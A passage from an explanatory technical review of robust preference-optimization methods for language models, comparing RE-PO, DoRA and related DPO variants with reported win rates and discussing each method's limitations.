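Their theorem shows that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones if the policy's probabilities already match the true preferences. That assumes much of what training is supposed to achieve. In a test with artificial errors and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the estimates followed the true values closely. The developers acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could make the method trust the wrong labels.

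When the data doesn't identify annotators, RE-PO treats all labels as the work of one annotator. On Mistral-7B, this raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.5% to 35.5%, the largest gain in the length-controlled results. Starting the annotator's reliability at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 instead of 0.9 gave only 30.9% to 31.4%. On Llama-3-8B, RE-PO raised DPO's win rate from 40.8% to 44.1%. With SimPO, however, RE-PO reached 46.9%, while label smoothing, which assumes the same small error rate for every label, reached 48.1%.

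Knowing who gave each label doesn't show whether a disagreement is an error. If most raters prefer long answers, RE-PO will treat someone who carefully and consistently prefers short ones as unreliable and give their labels less weight. So although the method handles careless labels well, it may make a policy less suitable for a population with more people like that rater.

### Keeping the worst case near trusted data

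Zhu and colleagues keep the worst-case weighting but limit what it can emphasise. Their concern is synthetic data, in which responses written by language models are mixed with responses that people prefer. Their method, DoRA, first trains small classifiers to estimate how likely each response is to come from the target distribution, represented by the human-preferred responses. It combines these estimates into a factor $v(z)$ for each data point and minimises

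$$\tau\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,v(z)\,\ell(z)/\tau}\big].$$

A pair now gets a large weight only if it has a high loss and resembles the target data. If the three pairs from the earlier example have factors of 1, 1 and 0.2, the third pair's share of the push falls from 85% under KLDPO to 19%. With this change, LIRE's win rate on dialogues was 84.0%, compared with 65.0% for plain worst-case weighting and 80.8% for the factor without worst-case weighting. On summaries it was 81.0%, still slightly below the 82.5% for LIRE with neither the factor nor worst-case weighting.

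On ordinary preference pairs the differences were smaller. Zhu and colleagues compared DoRA with Dr. DPO and with Robust DPO, a 2024 method that corrects the DPO loss for an assumed rate of swapped labels:

| Win rate on dialogues | Mistral-7B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.8% | 72.9% |
| Robust DPO | 77.8% | 74.2% |
| Dr. DPO | 75.2% | 73.0% |
| DPO with DoRA | 75.4% | 75.4% |

The reported uncertainties are between 0.9 and 2.2 points, so most of these gaps could be due to chance. Dr. DPO barely differs from DPO here, where no labels were deliberately swapped.

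DoRA depends on knowing which responses represent the target. In UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, the chosen responses come from many different models, so the classifiers have no single target to learn. On this dataset, DoRA lowered the length-controlled win rate of the list version of DPO from 18.8% to 18.3%, but raised LIRE's from 28.7% to 31.3%. A classifier trained on today's preferred responses also can't recognise what a future group of users will prefer unless someone first collects examples from that group.
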